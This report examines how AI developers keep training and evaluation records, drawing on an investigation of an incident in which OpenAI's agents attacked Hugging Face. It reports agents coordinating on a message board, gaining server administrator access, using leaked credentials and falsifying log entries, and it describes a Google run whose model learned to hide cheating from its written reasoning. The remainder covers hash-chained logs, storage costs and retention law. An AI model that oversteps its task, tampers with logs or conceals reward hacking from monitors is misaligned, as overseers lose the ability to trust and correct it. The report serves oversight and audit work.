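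The researchers also couldn't run the main model, an internal one that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI had encrypted the model's weights and blocked its own researchers from accessing them too. With access, an investigator could have put the model back in the same situation with one thing changed, such as a clearer instruction to stay within the task. Since OpenAI kept the weights, someone may still be able to run this test later if the company grants access.

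### Finding out what is missing

At first the outside researchers had far less of the record than they needed. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers could not tell from those transcripts how many others existed.

The researchers used the message board to check how much of the relevant activity they had. On their second visit, they drew 100 messages at random, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, finding three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the researchers had roughly 30%.

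OpenAI then searched more simply for any agent in those tests that had used the board, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to an agent but not to a particular action. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could plausibly be from about 86% to 97%, which is clearly above the earlier 30%.

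This check can't detect an agent that took part without posting, and it depends on the board being intact. Agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful deletions and thought them unlikely, but couldn't rule them out. Any deleted messages would be missing from the sample, so the coverage estimate might be too high.

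Some of the missing material was lost when the agents' containers, the closed environments they ran in, reset to an earlier state. The researchers estimated this loss at 3 to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some transcripts also seemed to end too early, though nobody could say how many. A company could prevent this uncertainty by numbering every run at launch, numbering every action within it, and storing the final count separately. An auditor could then compare the surviving records with those numbers to measure how complete they are.

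The two reports differ on what happened to the earlier messages. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July and that, by OpenAI's account, this erased the messages on the old board. In its own report, OpenAI writes that it took the old server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Both could be true if the new server started empty and the old disks survived. Either way, the researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch and no messages from the ten days before it.

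The transcripts also recorded only approximate start and end times for each run, not the times of individual actions, which made it hard to establish which agent did something first and which agents were copying. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

The researchers had to estimate when the actions happened. They looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and spaced the actions in between evenly. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test made the method look more accurate than it was, because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden one usually had a close neighbour. Recording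 the time of each action from the start would have taken a few bytes per entry.

### Keeping logs out of the model's reach

Agents had falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot. An automated search identified at least 96 such transcripts but missed others, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with what Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Perhaps the graders and monitors use a different log, or perhaps OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after it was recorded. An unaltered log can still be wrong if it received false information. The company therefore has to protect the program that writes the log as well as the stored file.

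OpenAI's choice to record transcripts in a separate system worked well. Agents often edited the log files they could reach, but those edits did not affect the transcripts.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a *hash chain* to make later changes visible. Each entry in the log carries a hash computed from its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *e*ₙ is the *n*th entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ₙ is the resulting hash. The first entry uses a fixed word in place of an earlier hash. If someone changes entry 40, its contents no longer match its hash. If they replace that hash too, entry 41's hash no longer matches. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning will see where it breaks.

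An intruder with control of the whole file can get around this by recomputing every hash from entry 40 onwards. Cutting off the last 200 entries also leaves a chain that looks valid. If the latest hash and the entry count are sent to an outside party at regular intervals, say every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour without leaving a trace. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, but their working software implements only the basic chain.

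No chain can reveal an event that nobody logged. Bengio and colleagues make whoever runs the system that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping records consistent across them. In July there was no such system, because the agents were not supposed to communicate. The message board survived as evidence only because the server happened to store what agents wrote there. OpenAI could have planned for this by logging all traffic to services its agents shared, whether or not it expected them to communicate.

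Companies also need to limit who can read their logs. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's advice to secure logs separately, since they can contain sensitive inputs. The copied message board is an extreme example because agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials there. Leaving such material where other agents can find it is also dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model used secrets that earlier agents had left in shared storage. A company investigating an incident should keep a sealed, exact copy of the logs, revoke any credentials in it, and give most readers a version without them.

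### Reading a log that no person could finish

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged ten million, they would take up about 52 gigabytes in total, which would fit on a phone. Reading them was harder than storing them. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided. That is roughly $300 per transcript, though the total also covered repeated searches and work on the message board.

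Three people could not have done this in six days without AI readers. The readers ran twelve searches across the whole set, each for one kind of behaviour, and picked out passages for the researchers to check. They also made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The researchers discovered some of them in follow-up analysis, then added a search for tampering and found many more.

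The readers' judgement was also a problem. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one description of a plainly deceptive act didn't make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the researchers were partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. The researchers noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one.

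Keeping an AI-written summary and deleting the transcripts would therefore be a mistake. Schellenberg's objection to replacing files with an official history applies more strongly here, because the AI readers made errors that a careful historian would not. If the company keeps the originals, a later auditor can reread them with a better model, or with models from two developers, and compare the results. If it also keeps the first readers' instructions and findings, the auditor can see what they searched for.

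### What Google learned from a training mistake

Written reasoning was some of the best evidence in the OpenAI case because the agents openly described what they were doing. A model can stop doing this if training penalizes it for what it writes.

Google found this in one of its own training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (Cheng, 2026).

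Google needed the reasoning and the matching solutions from both the beginning and the end of the run to measure this. If Google had kept only the reasoning, the model would have seemed to be cheating less. The solutions would have shown that it was cheating more, but Google also needed the reasoning to see that the model had stopped mentioning it. Test scores would not have shown either change, and Google could not have used the final weights alone to compare the end of the run with the beginning.

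Google also needed a second run to identify the cause, since a model might stop mentioning its shortcuts for other reasons. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from one pair of runs. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether Google had stored the model's attempts or generated new ones from saved checkpoints. Stored transcripts would be more direct evidence because they contain what the model wrote during training.

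An auditor who reads a model's reasoning years later will need to know whether training rewarded or penalized that reasoning. The company should therefore keep the transcripts together with the reward code and settings, and a note of any mistakes it found. Google examined a small existing run that was not part of any production model. A retention rule that covered only released models would have let Google delete that run.

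## What it costs to keep the material

Storage is getting more expensive in 2026, after decades of falling prices. Any estimate of what it costs to keep every file from a training run has to start from the new prices, not from the usual assumption that storage gets cheaper every year.

### The end of falling prices

From the 1980s until about 2010, the price of a terabyte of disk fell by about 30 to 40% a year. At 35%, a file that costs $100 a year to store costs about $12 a year five years later, so the cost of keeping old files hardly mattered. The decline then slowed because engineers found it harder to pack data more densely, floods in Thailand shut down factories in 2011, and mergers left only three manufacturers: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba.

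*Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) reviews eight years of receipts for drives bought for a home server. The price per terabyte fell from $18.00 in November 2018 to $11.11 in October 2023, only about 9% a year, then rose to $14.00 by May 2025. In the Black Friday sales of November 2026, a 20-terabyte drive that had cost $249.99 two years earlier was on offer at $549.99, or $27.50 per terabyte. Kretzschmar has no commercial interest in the prices, but one buyer's receipts can't represent a whole industry.

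VDURA, which sells storage systems, reports the steepest price rise in its index, *SSD Prices Settle Into a Costly New Normal at ~6.5x Year-Ago Levels* (2026). The index tracks hard drives, which store data on spinning magnetic disks, and solid-state drives (SSDs), which use flash memory chips and are much faster.

| Quarter | 30 TB hard drive | 30 TB enterprise SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $495 | $3,460 |
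| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $580 | $7,765 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $755 | $17,500 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1,158 | $18,900 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (August) | $1,216 | $22,600 |

VDURA's systems combine flash with hard drives, so the company benefits when flash on its own looks expensive. It has less reason to exaggerate the price of hard drives, which it has to buy for these systems. In April, VDURA also raised its figure for the early 2026 SSD price from $10,950 to $17,500 without explaining why, according to Tom's Hardware's *Vdura hikes its enterprise SSD pricing*.

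Other sources also show hard drive prices rising, but by less. In October 2026 Western Digital's finance chief told analysts that the company's average price per terabyte had risen 28% in a year, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a Chinese account of the call. A year earlier the company had shipped 183 exabytes of data-centre drives (an exabyte is a million terabytes) for $2.51 billion, according to StorageNewsletter's *Western Digital* (2025). That works out at $13.70 per terabyte, and a 28% rise would bring it to about $17.50. VDURA's August price, $40.53, is more than twice that.

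Long-term contracts probably explain much of the gap. Seagate and Western Digital have sold all the data-centre drives they can make through 2027, and Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* notes that buyers without a contract have to pay that day's market price. A large AI company that gets its storage through a cloud provider may therefore pay less than half of VDURA's price, while a university or a small auditing firm may pay the full price.

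Prices are rising because drives are scarce, even though they are still getting cheaper to make. 虎嗅网's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), an industry analysis from a Chinese business site, estimates that Seagate's cost per terabyte fell by about 15% in its last financial year. But demand for data-centre drives is growing by 40 to 50% a year and supply by only 30 to 35%, and the analysis expects little extra supply before 2028. Compton's *Western Digital Earnings* (2026) reports that Western Digital's managers think price rises could slow after three or four more quarters. Flash may take as long to recover. According to Sozinov's *SSD prices explode by 303 % in a year*, the research firm TrendForce forecasts that enterprise SSD prices will rise another 23 to 28% in the last quarter of 2026, and new factories may not help much until the second half of 2027.

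It would be reasonable to budget for about two years of high prices followed by a slow decline, but not for a return to price drops of 35% a year.

### A run with a thousand checkpoints

A hypothetical company spends $500 million on computing to train a model with one trillion parameters and saves 1,000 full checkpoints at even intervals.

For a model with one trillion parameters, a weights-only checkpoint takes 2 terabytes, at 2 bytes per parameter. A full checkpoint also includes a higher-precision copy of the weights and the optimizer's two averages, at 4 bytes per parameter each, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes. A series of 1,000 full checkpoints takes 14,000 terabytes and would fill about 467 drives of 30 terabytes.

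The price of storing one copy depends heavily on where the company puts it:

| Storage | Price per terabyte | One copy of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, VDURA, third quarter of 2025 | $16.50 | $231,000 |
| Hard drives, VDURA, August 2026 | $40.53 | $567,000 |
| Hard drives, Kretzschmar's shop price, November 2026 | $27.50 | $385,000 |
| Hard drives, estimated Western Digital average, autumn 2026 | About $17.50 | $245,000 |
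| Enterprise SSDs, VDURA, August 2026 | $753 | $10.5 million |
| LTO-9 tape cartridges, 2025 | $5.00–5.50 | $70,000–77,000 |
| Amazon's cheapest archive service, 2025 | $11.88 a year | $166,000 a year |

Tape is by far the cheapest storage medium. In 2025 an LTO-9 cartridge, a common type in data centres, held 18 terabytes and cost roughly $90 to $100. A drive to read and write the tapes cost several thousand dollars more. Amazon launched its archive service, S3 Glacier Deep Archive, in 2019 at about $1 per terabyte a month and still charged that in 2025. The fee covers the building, the electricity and replacing broken equipment. Customers wait hours for a file and pay extra to retrieve it.

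At VDURA's August price, one copy of the series on hard drives costs only 0.11% of what the company spent on computing, even though the price has more than doubled in a year. The company should also be able to find the drives despite the shortage, since 14 petabytes is less than 0.01% of what Western Digital alone shipped in one quarter of 2025.

Training programs often write checkpoints to flash drives (SSDs) first because the chips would otherwise sit idle while they wait for slower disks. Leaving the series there would tie up more than $10 million of equipment, so engineers have a strong reason to delete old checkpoints quickly, and they probably will unless someone has arranged to move the checkpoints to disk or tape.

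### Smaller checkpoints

The figure of 14 bytes is a convention, and a company can store less without losing anything. Leaving out the 16-bit weights, as the Olmo-core engineers did, would shrink the series to 12 petabytes.

Newer training methods make checkpoints even smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek stored both of the optimizer's averages in 16 bits when it trained its V3 model, so a checkpoint that also omits the 16-bit weights takes 8 bytes per parameter. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, an optimizer that keeps one average for most weights instead of two. With a 32-bit average, that also comes to about 8 bytes per parameter. Either method would cut the hypothetical series to 8 petabytes, or $324,000 of disk at the August price.

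The company can also shrink the weights, to 1 terabyte in an 8-bit format or a little over half a terabyte in a 4-bit format. But converting a 16-bit model to 4 bits creates a slightly different model. An auditor who gets a dangerous answer from the 4-bit copy can't be sure that the original would have given it. The company should therefore keep the weights in the format that its testers or customers used. It can still use lossless compression, which restores every bit and typically reduces the size of 16-bit weights by about 30%.

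The hypothetical run has only one series, but a real company also has failed runs, parallel copies from the later stages and hundreds of small trials. If these together were twice the size of the main series, keeping everything on disk would cost about $1.7 million.

### Text is cheap

Suppose the company trained the model on 20 trillion tokens, which take up 80 terabytes at four bytes each, and that the raw text was ten times as large. Suppose also that reinforcement learning produced 100 million attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and testing produced a million transcripts of 100,000 tokens each.

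| Material | Size | Disk for one copy, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 full checkpoints | 14,000 TB | $567,000 |
| The same 1,000 checkpoints, weights only | 2,000 TB | $81,000 |
| Raw text | 800 TB | $32,000 |
| Filtered and ordered training text | 80 TB | $3,200 |
| Training transcripts | 8 TB | $320 |
| Evaluation transcripts | 0.4 TB | $16 |

All the transcripts would easily fit on one hard drive. Storage costs would stay low even if these assumptions were badly wrong. If the evaluation transcripts averaged ten million tokens, which is plausible for agents that work for days, they would take up 40 terabytes, and the disk space would cost about $1,600. The price of disk is therefore not a good reason to delete transcripts, though a company may have other good reasons, such as privacy.

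Some of the material around the text takes up much more space. A full record of a test includes the final state of the environment, and if a million test runs each left a gigabyte of files, they would take up a petabyte. The company could save most of that space by storing only the files that changed. A million hours of training video, at a gigabyte an hour, would also take up a petabyte. A service that handles 100 trillion tokens a month would add 4.8 petabytes of text to its usage records each year, and within three years those records would take up more space than the checkpoints.

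### Training again instead of storing

The company could keep fewer checkpoints and repeat part of the training if somebody needed one it hadn't kept. With 50 checkpoints, each interval is a fiftieth of the run, so redoing one costs about $10 million. If the whole run took 100 days, redoing an interval would also occupy as many chips as the original run for two days.

Storing 50 full checkpoints on disk costs only $28,000. Keeping all 1,000 adds about $539,000 but reduces the cost of rerunning the training between consecutive checkpoints to $500,000. The extra storage therefore costs about as much as one of these shorter reruns, and the company never needs to do a longer one.

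Whether the extra checkpoints are worth storing depends on how likely a replay is. They would save about $9.5 million if an investigator needed to redo one interval, which justifies the price of the disks if the chance of that is above roughly 6%. But drives need power, space and replacement, and a careful company would want a second copy. Two copies of the extra 950 checkpoints at Amazon's archive price would cost about $2.8 million over ten years, allowing for 3% interest, so the chance would have to be above 29%. For most runs it is probably lower, because investigators will rarely need to retrain a model from one exact point. The possibility of a replay is therefore a good reason to keep some full checkpoints, but it does little to justify keeping a thousand.

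Waiting also makes a replay cheaper. If computing costs fall 30% a year, replaying a training interval that originally cost $10 million will cost about $1.7 million in five years. But by then the company will probably have replaced the chips and software that an exact replay needs.

Replaying a training run doesn't normally reproduce a deleted checkpoint, because rounding differences lead to different weights. An investigator can still use the new run to test whether a batch of data causes a fault, but she needs the original weights to establish what the original model would have done on a certain date. Storing the entire series of weights-only checkpoints costs $81,000 in disk space.

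### A fund that pays for storage

The figures so far mostly cover buying the storage once, but someone also has to pay for it every year, perhaps long after the company has stopped selling the model. David Rosenthal, an engineer who helped found the LOCKSS digital preservation programme at Stanford University, treats this as an endowment and asks how much money must be set aside today for the fund and its interest to cover storage forever.

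In the simplest version, storage costs *C* in the first year, its cost falls by a fraction *k* every year, and the fund earns interest at a rate *r*. The company pays at the start of each year, so the first payment is *C*. The second is *C*(1 − *k*), but the money for it earns a year's interest first, so the fund needs only *C*(1 − *k*)/(1 + *r*) today. Each later payment multiplies this by the same factor again. Adding up the endless series gives

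fund = *C*(1 + *r*)/(*r* + *k*)

With interest at 3%, the fund has to hold this many times the first year's cost:

| Yearly change in storage cost | To store forever | To store for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 20% | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Falls 10% | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Stays flat | 34 | 8.8 |
| Rises 3% | No fund is large enough | 10 |

At Amazon's archive price, *C* is $166,000 for the hypothetical series. The company could store one copy forever for about $745,000 if prices fell by 20% a year, but would need $5.7 million if prices stayed flat. The table shows why Rosenthal has warned since the early 2010s that permanent storage would be far more expensive than libraries had planned for if prices fell more slowly.

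How long a company stores its checkpoints matters as much as the price of storage. Over ten years, storage costs only about twice as much if prices stay flat as it does if they fall 20% a year, because most of the extra expense of permanent storage comes decades later. A company that promises to keep its checkpoints for ten years therefore takes a fairly small risk on disk prices, while a promise to keep them permanently depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

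A temporary rise in storage costs would add less to the long-term bill than a permanent end to their decline. If costs rose by 25% a year for two years and then fell by 10% a year, a fund to pay for storage indefinitely would need 13.9 times the first year's cost, compared with 7.9 times if the 10% annual fall began at once.

The formula also assumes that the whole cost falls at one rate, but wages don't fall with the price of disks. If half of the first year's cost is labour whose price stays constant and half is storage that gets 20% cheaper every year, the fund needs about 19 times the first year's cost. That is more than four times what it would need if the whole cost fell by 20% a year.

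### Staff, copying and checks

Drives often make up less than half the price of a working storage system. VDURA estimates that one of its 25-petabyte systems costs $12.86 million over three years. At VDURA's August prices, the drives would account for at most about $5.3 million of that. The system is built for speed, and an archive could use simpler equipment, but it would still need servers, power, repairs and protection against theft.

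The archive would also need staff for work such as labelling the files, controlling who can open them and making sure somebody still knows how to run the old software. If an engineer who costs the company $300,000 a year spent a quarter of her time on this, it would add $75,000 a year, nearly half of Amazon's fee for one copy.

Preparing text for outsiders can cost far more than storing it. Before an auditor reads the evaluation transcripts, the company may have to remove personal details and passwords. At $1 per million tokens, having a model do this would cost $100,000, while the disk space for the transcripts costs $16. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack likewise used about $400,000 of AI credits, mostly to read transcripts that would fit on roughly $2 worth of disk. The company can leave its transcripts sealed and pay to prepare only the ones an auditor asks for.

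Old copies also wear out or become unreadable. Companies commonly replace hard drives after about five years, so a ten-year archive on disk needs a second set. Tape can last for decades, but the machines that read it become obsolete much sooner. The newest generation, LTO-10, can't read LTO-9 cartridges. A company that wants to move its archive has to copy it while it still has working machines of the old type. An LTO-9 machine writes about 400 megabytes a second, so writing 14 petabytes would take one machine more than a year, or ten machines about six weeks.

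Between moves, someone has to check that the files are still intact. Makers of data-centre drives typically allow for one unreadable spot in every 10¹⁵ bits, which could mean about 110 of them in a single pass through the series. The usual protection is to read the files regularly, recompute their hashes and repair any damage from a second copy. On hard drives this costs little, since each 30-terabyte drive can read its own contents in a day or two. If the files are in Amazon's archive, the company has to retrieve them first, and at the 2025 price for the slowest retrieval, $2.50 per terabyte, one complete check would cost $35,000. Four complete checks a year would nearly double the cost of storage, so the company might usually check only a random sample.

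Moving files out of the cloud costs more than reading them there. At Amazon's 2025 list prices, sending the whole series to another site would cost about $700,000, which is more than four years of storage fees. Amazon has offered to waive this charge for customers who leave altogether. An auditor who needs only one full checkpoint would pay about $1,500 to move it. To then run the model, she would need 2 terabytes of memory for the weights alone, or at least eleven chips with 192 gigabytes each. The disk that holds those weights costs $81, but renting sixteen such chips for two weeks at $4 an hour each would cost about $21,500.

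## What laws and company promises now require

A record-keeping rule can require a company to keep the original material, such as test transcripts, or only a description of it. An auditor who has only a description can check whether the company's account is consistent, but not whether it is true. Most current AI rules require only descriptions. The few that require more cover a small part of the record or are not yet law.

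Apart from these rules, companies must preserve evidence when they expect a lawsuit, and data-protection law may require them to delete personal data.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, and it adds duties for the makers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". A code of practice published in July 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others have to show it another way. The list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

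That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets two retention periods. The longer one, in Measure 10.1, lasts at least ten years after a model goes on the market. During that time, the company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the safety evaluations and their results, and the safeguards. A company that keeps these descriptions could delete every transcript and still comply with this measure.

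The same measure requires companies to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. This requirement comes after the ten-year rule but doesn't specify a retention period, so it is unclear how long companies must keep these records. Schellenberg would have given these records priority because they show how the organisation reached its decisions.

Measure 10.1 also requires companies to keep their descriptions up to date, but it doesn't mention earlier versions. The Code's Transparency chapter, which applies to all general-purpose models, requires companies to keep earlier versions of the documentation it requires. (AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws, has a copy under the title *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.) According to the law firm Freshfields, this documentation includes the training process, the data used for training and testing,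 and the computing and energy used. Companies must keep it for ten years and, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code*, protect it from unintended changes. But the documentation only describes the data, so nobody could use it to check whether a company had trained on a particular web page.

The Code requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. This gives companies a reason to keep their transcripts for a while, since they couldn't supply deleted ones, but the Code doesn't set a period.

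The second retention period, in Measure 9.4, covers serious incidents. A company has to keep its documentation of an incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. The documentation includes the chain of events, the company's response, and an analysis of the cause, with a description of the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. The company also has to describe what material it holds about the model's part in the incident, but the Code doesn't clearly require it to keep that material.

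The main difficulty is that companies can't gather this information only in retrospect. Samwald and colleagues write in their introduction that by the time companies notice an incident, the information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented". They therefore want companies to track it in advance. But they set no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs that nobody has yet connected to an incident. In the Hugging Face case, about 90 days passed before OpenAI made that connection.

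### What New York dropped

New York came close to a stronger rule with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The signed text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have required large developers to record the specific tests they used to assess a model, and the results, in enough detail for third parties to "replicate the testing procedure". Developers would have had to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. For a model in use from 2026 to 2032, that would have meant until 2037, a year longer than the EU's ten years from market placement. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

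Even this rule required only information about the tests, not everything they produced. To repeat a test, an outsider needs the tasks, prompts, settings, tools and scoring rules, so developers would have had to keep those or something very close to them. She also needs the model, though not the original transcripts, and the act didn't require anyone to keep the weights. Even without the weights, she could have found faulty tasks or a scorer that ignored cheating, which she can't reliably do from a general description.

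The replication duty may have been in force, on paper, for only eight days, if at all. The original act was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates Hochul's signature on the amendment, which she had negotiated with the legislature, to 27 March.

The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, does not require developers to keep test records. Its only retention rule covers the documents that developers have to publish, such as their safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. A developer that redacts part of one of these documents, for example to protect a trade secret, has to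 keep the redacted information for five years.

California already had the same rule in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* both find that the two laws require developers to publish largely the same information.

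This rule does require companies to keep original material, but only the text they redact. If a company publishes a 200-page safety report with three paragraphs blacked out, it has to keep those three paragraphs. If the writer leaves them out from the start, the company has nothing to keep. A company with something awkward to hide is therefore slightly better off omitting it than redacting it, provided that the omission doesn't make the report misleading.

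### How a promise can become enforceable

California and New York both penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, the document in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risks, but neither lists a failure to keep records among the violations it penalises. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

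If a company promised in its framework to keep all safety-test transcripts for ten years, a state attorney general could enforce that promise. The company could still change the promise, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This is probably the strongest retention duty available under current American AI law, but it applies only to companies that volunteer for it, and many of their lawyers will presumably advise against doing so.

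New York also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company had deleted its test results, the state would find it harder to prove that a statement was false. But the law exempts statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and the test results may be the company's best proof of both. An honest company therefore has some reason to keep them even without a retention rule.

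The New York office that will administer the law can make regulations to implement it and may consider further reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. It could use these powers to ask for more detail about tests. It probably could not bring back the replication rule, since the legislature has just removed it.

### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want a federal law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced one bipartisan proposal on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three retention clauses.

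The first copies the state rule on redactions and improves on it. A developer would have to keep the redacted information for at least five years and also send the government an unredacted copy, so the government would still have one if the company lost or destroyed its own.

The second clause concerns a yearly outside audit of whether a large developer has followed its framework. The developer would have to keep the full audit report for as long as it deployed a model, plus five years, but would not have to keep the material the auditor had read. The bill would also let the developer require the auditor to read that material on its premises and forbid the auditor to copy or remove anything. The report might then be the only lasting record of the evidence, leaving a second auditor little to check it against.

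The third clause applies to "very large" developers, those that in the past three years have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their safety measures are adequate. Both the developer and the assessor would have to keep each report and the "materials supporting the report" for at least five years.

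The bill doesn't define those materials, so they might include transcripts, scoring code and perhaps the tested weights, or only the assessor's notes. A broad reading fits the bill's purpose better, because the government could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and nobody can do that from notes alone. If Congress takes up the bill, defining the term would help later audits more than extending the retention period.

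The clause is also weakly enforced. The bill lists the duties in that part that carry a fine of up to $1 million a day, and this one isn't on the list. The Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, but that wouldn't restore deleted files. The assessor would face a greater risk than the developer, because it could lose its licence for failing to keep its copy.

None of this is law as of December 2026, and the text is still changing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan alongside two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine records before a company deleted them. This would help only with questions the evaluators thought to ask at the time.

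### Models that belong to the government

American federal agencies face much stricter rules than companies do. They can't destroy a federal record unless the National Archives has approved a retention schedule for it. The definition of a record, which resembles Schellenberg's, covers recorded information that an agency has to preserve as evidence of its organisation and decisions or for the "informational value" of the data.

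The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies this definition to AI. Models, algorithms and code that an agency writes, or pays a contractor to write, are likely to be records. Copies of agency records that it uses to train a model are also likely to be records. Commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not records unless the agency modifies them significantly. Data that the government doesn't own is not a record either. A log of employees' prompts becomes a record if the agency uses it, for instance to investigate an employee.

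If a benefits agency pays a contractor to build a model that sorts claims, and trains it on copies of 200,000 old claims, the model and the copies would probably both be records. The general schedules that the National Archives issues for all agencies already cover the design and testing of the system, but they don't yet cover collections of data that an agency manages separately to train AI. Until the National Archives approves a schedule for the copied claims, the agency has to keep them, even if the original claims are due for destruction.

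The agency therefore keeps material by default until someone authorises its deletion, whereas a company may usually delete material unless a rule or a lawsuit prevents it. The guidance doesn't bind the companies that sell models to the government. Under the guidance, information on a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude isn't necessarily a federal record, so an agency that wants evidence of how its staff used a commercial model has to save the logs itself.

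### Audit papers and clinical trials

Older industries had the same debate after their own failures. In 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded large quantities of papers about their client Enron after managers reminded them of the firm's document retention policy. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the rules that followed, auditors of listed American companies must keep their working papers for seven years, along with messages and other documents that contain conclusions, analyses or financial data about the audit. An auditor who deliberately breaks the law's retention rules can go to prison for up to ten years, and anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to twenty.

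The Securities and Exchange Commission requires auditors to keep documents on significant matters even if these contradict their final conclusion. AI rules lack this requirement. A similar rule for AI releases would make a company keep an engineer's written objection, the document it has most reason to discard.

Regulation 536/2014 sets a longer retention period for clinical trials in the EU. The sponsor of a drug trial and the doctor who runs it must keep a master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. The file must contain the documents an inspector needs to check how they conducted the trial and whether the data are sound. The sponsor must name the people in charge of the archive, keep the file legible throughout that period, and make any alteration traceable. If the sponsor transfers the file to another company, the new owner takes over these duties.

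| Rule | What someone has to keep | Thing or description? | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 10.1 | Accounts of the model, its tests and its safeguards | Description | 10 years from market placement |
| EU Code, Measure 9.4 | Documentation of serious incidents | Mostly description | 5 years from the incident or document, whichever is later |
| RAISE Act as signed in 2025 | Details of tests and results | Description, but enough to repeat the procedure | Deployment plus 5 years |
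| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 | Redacted parts of published documents | Thing | 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audits (bill) | The full audit report | Description | Deployment plus 5 years |
| FRONTIER Act, assessments (bill) | Reports and supporting materials | Thing, on a broad reading | 5 years |
| US financial audits | Working papers and related messages | Thing | 7 years |
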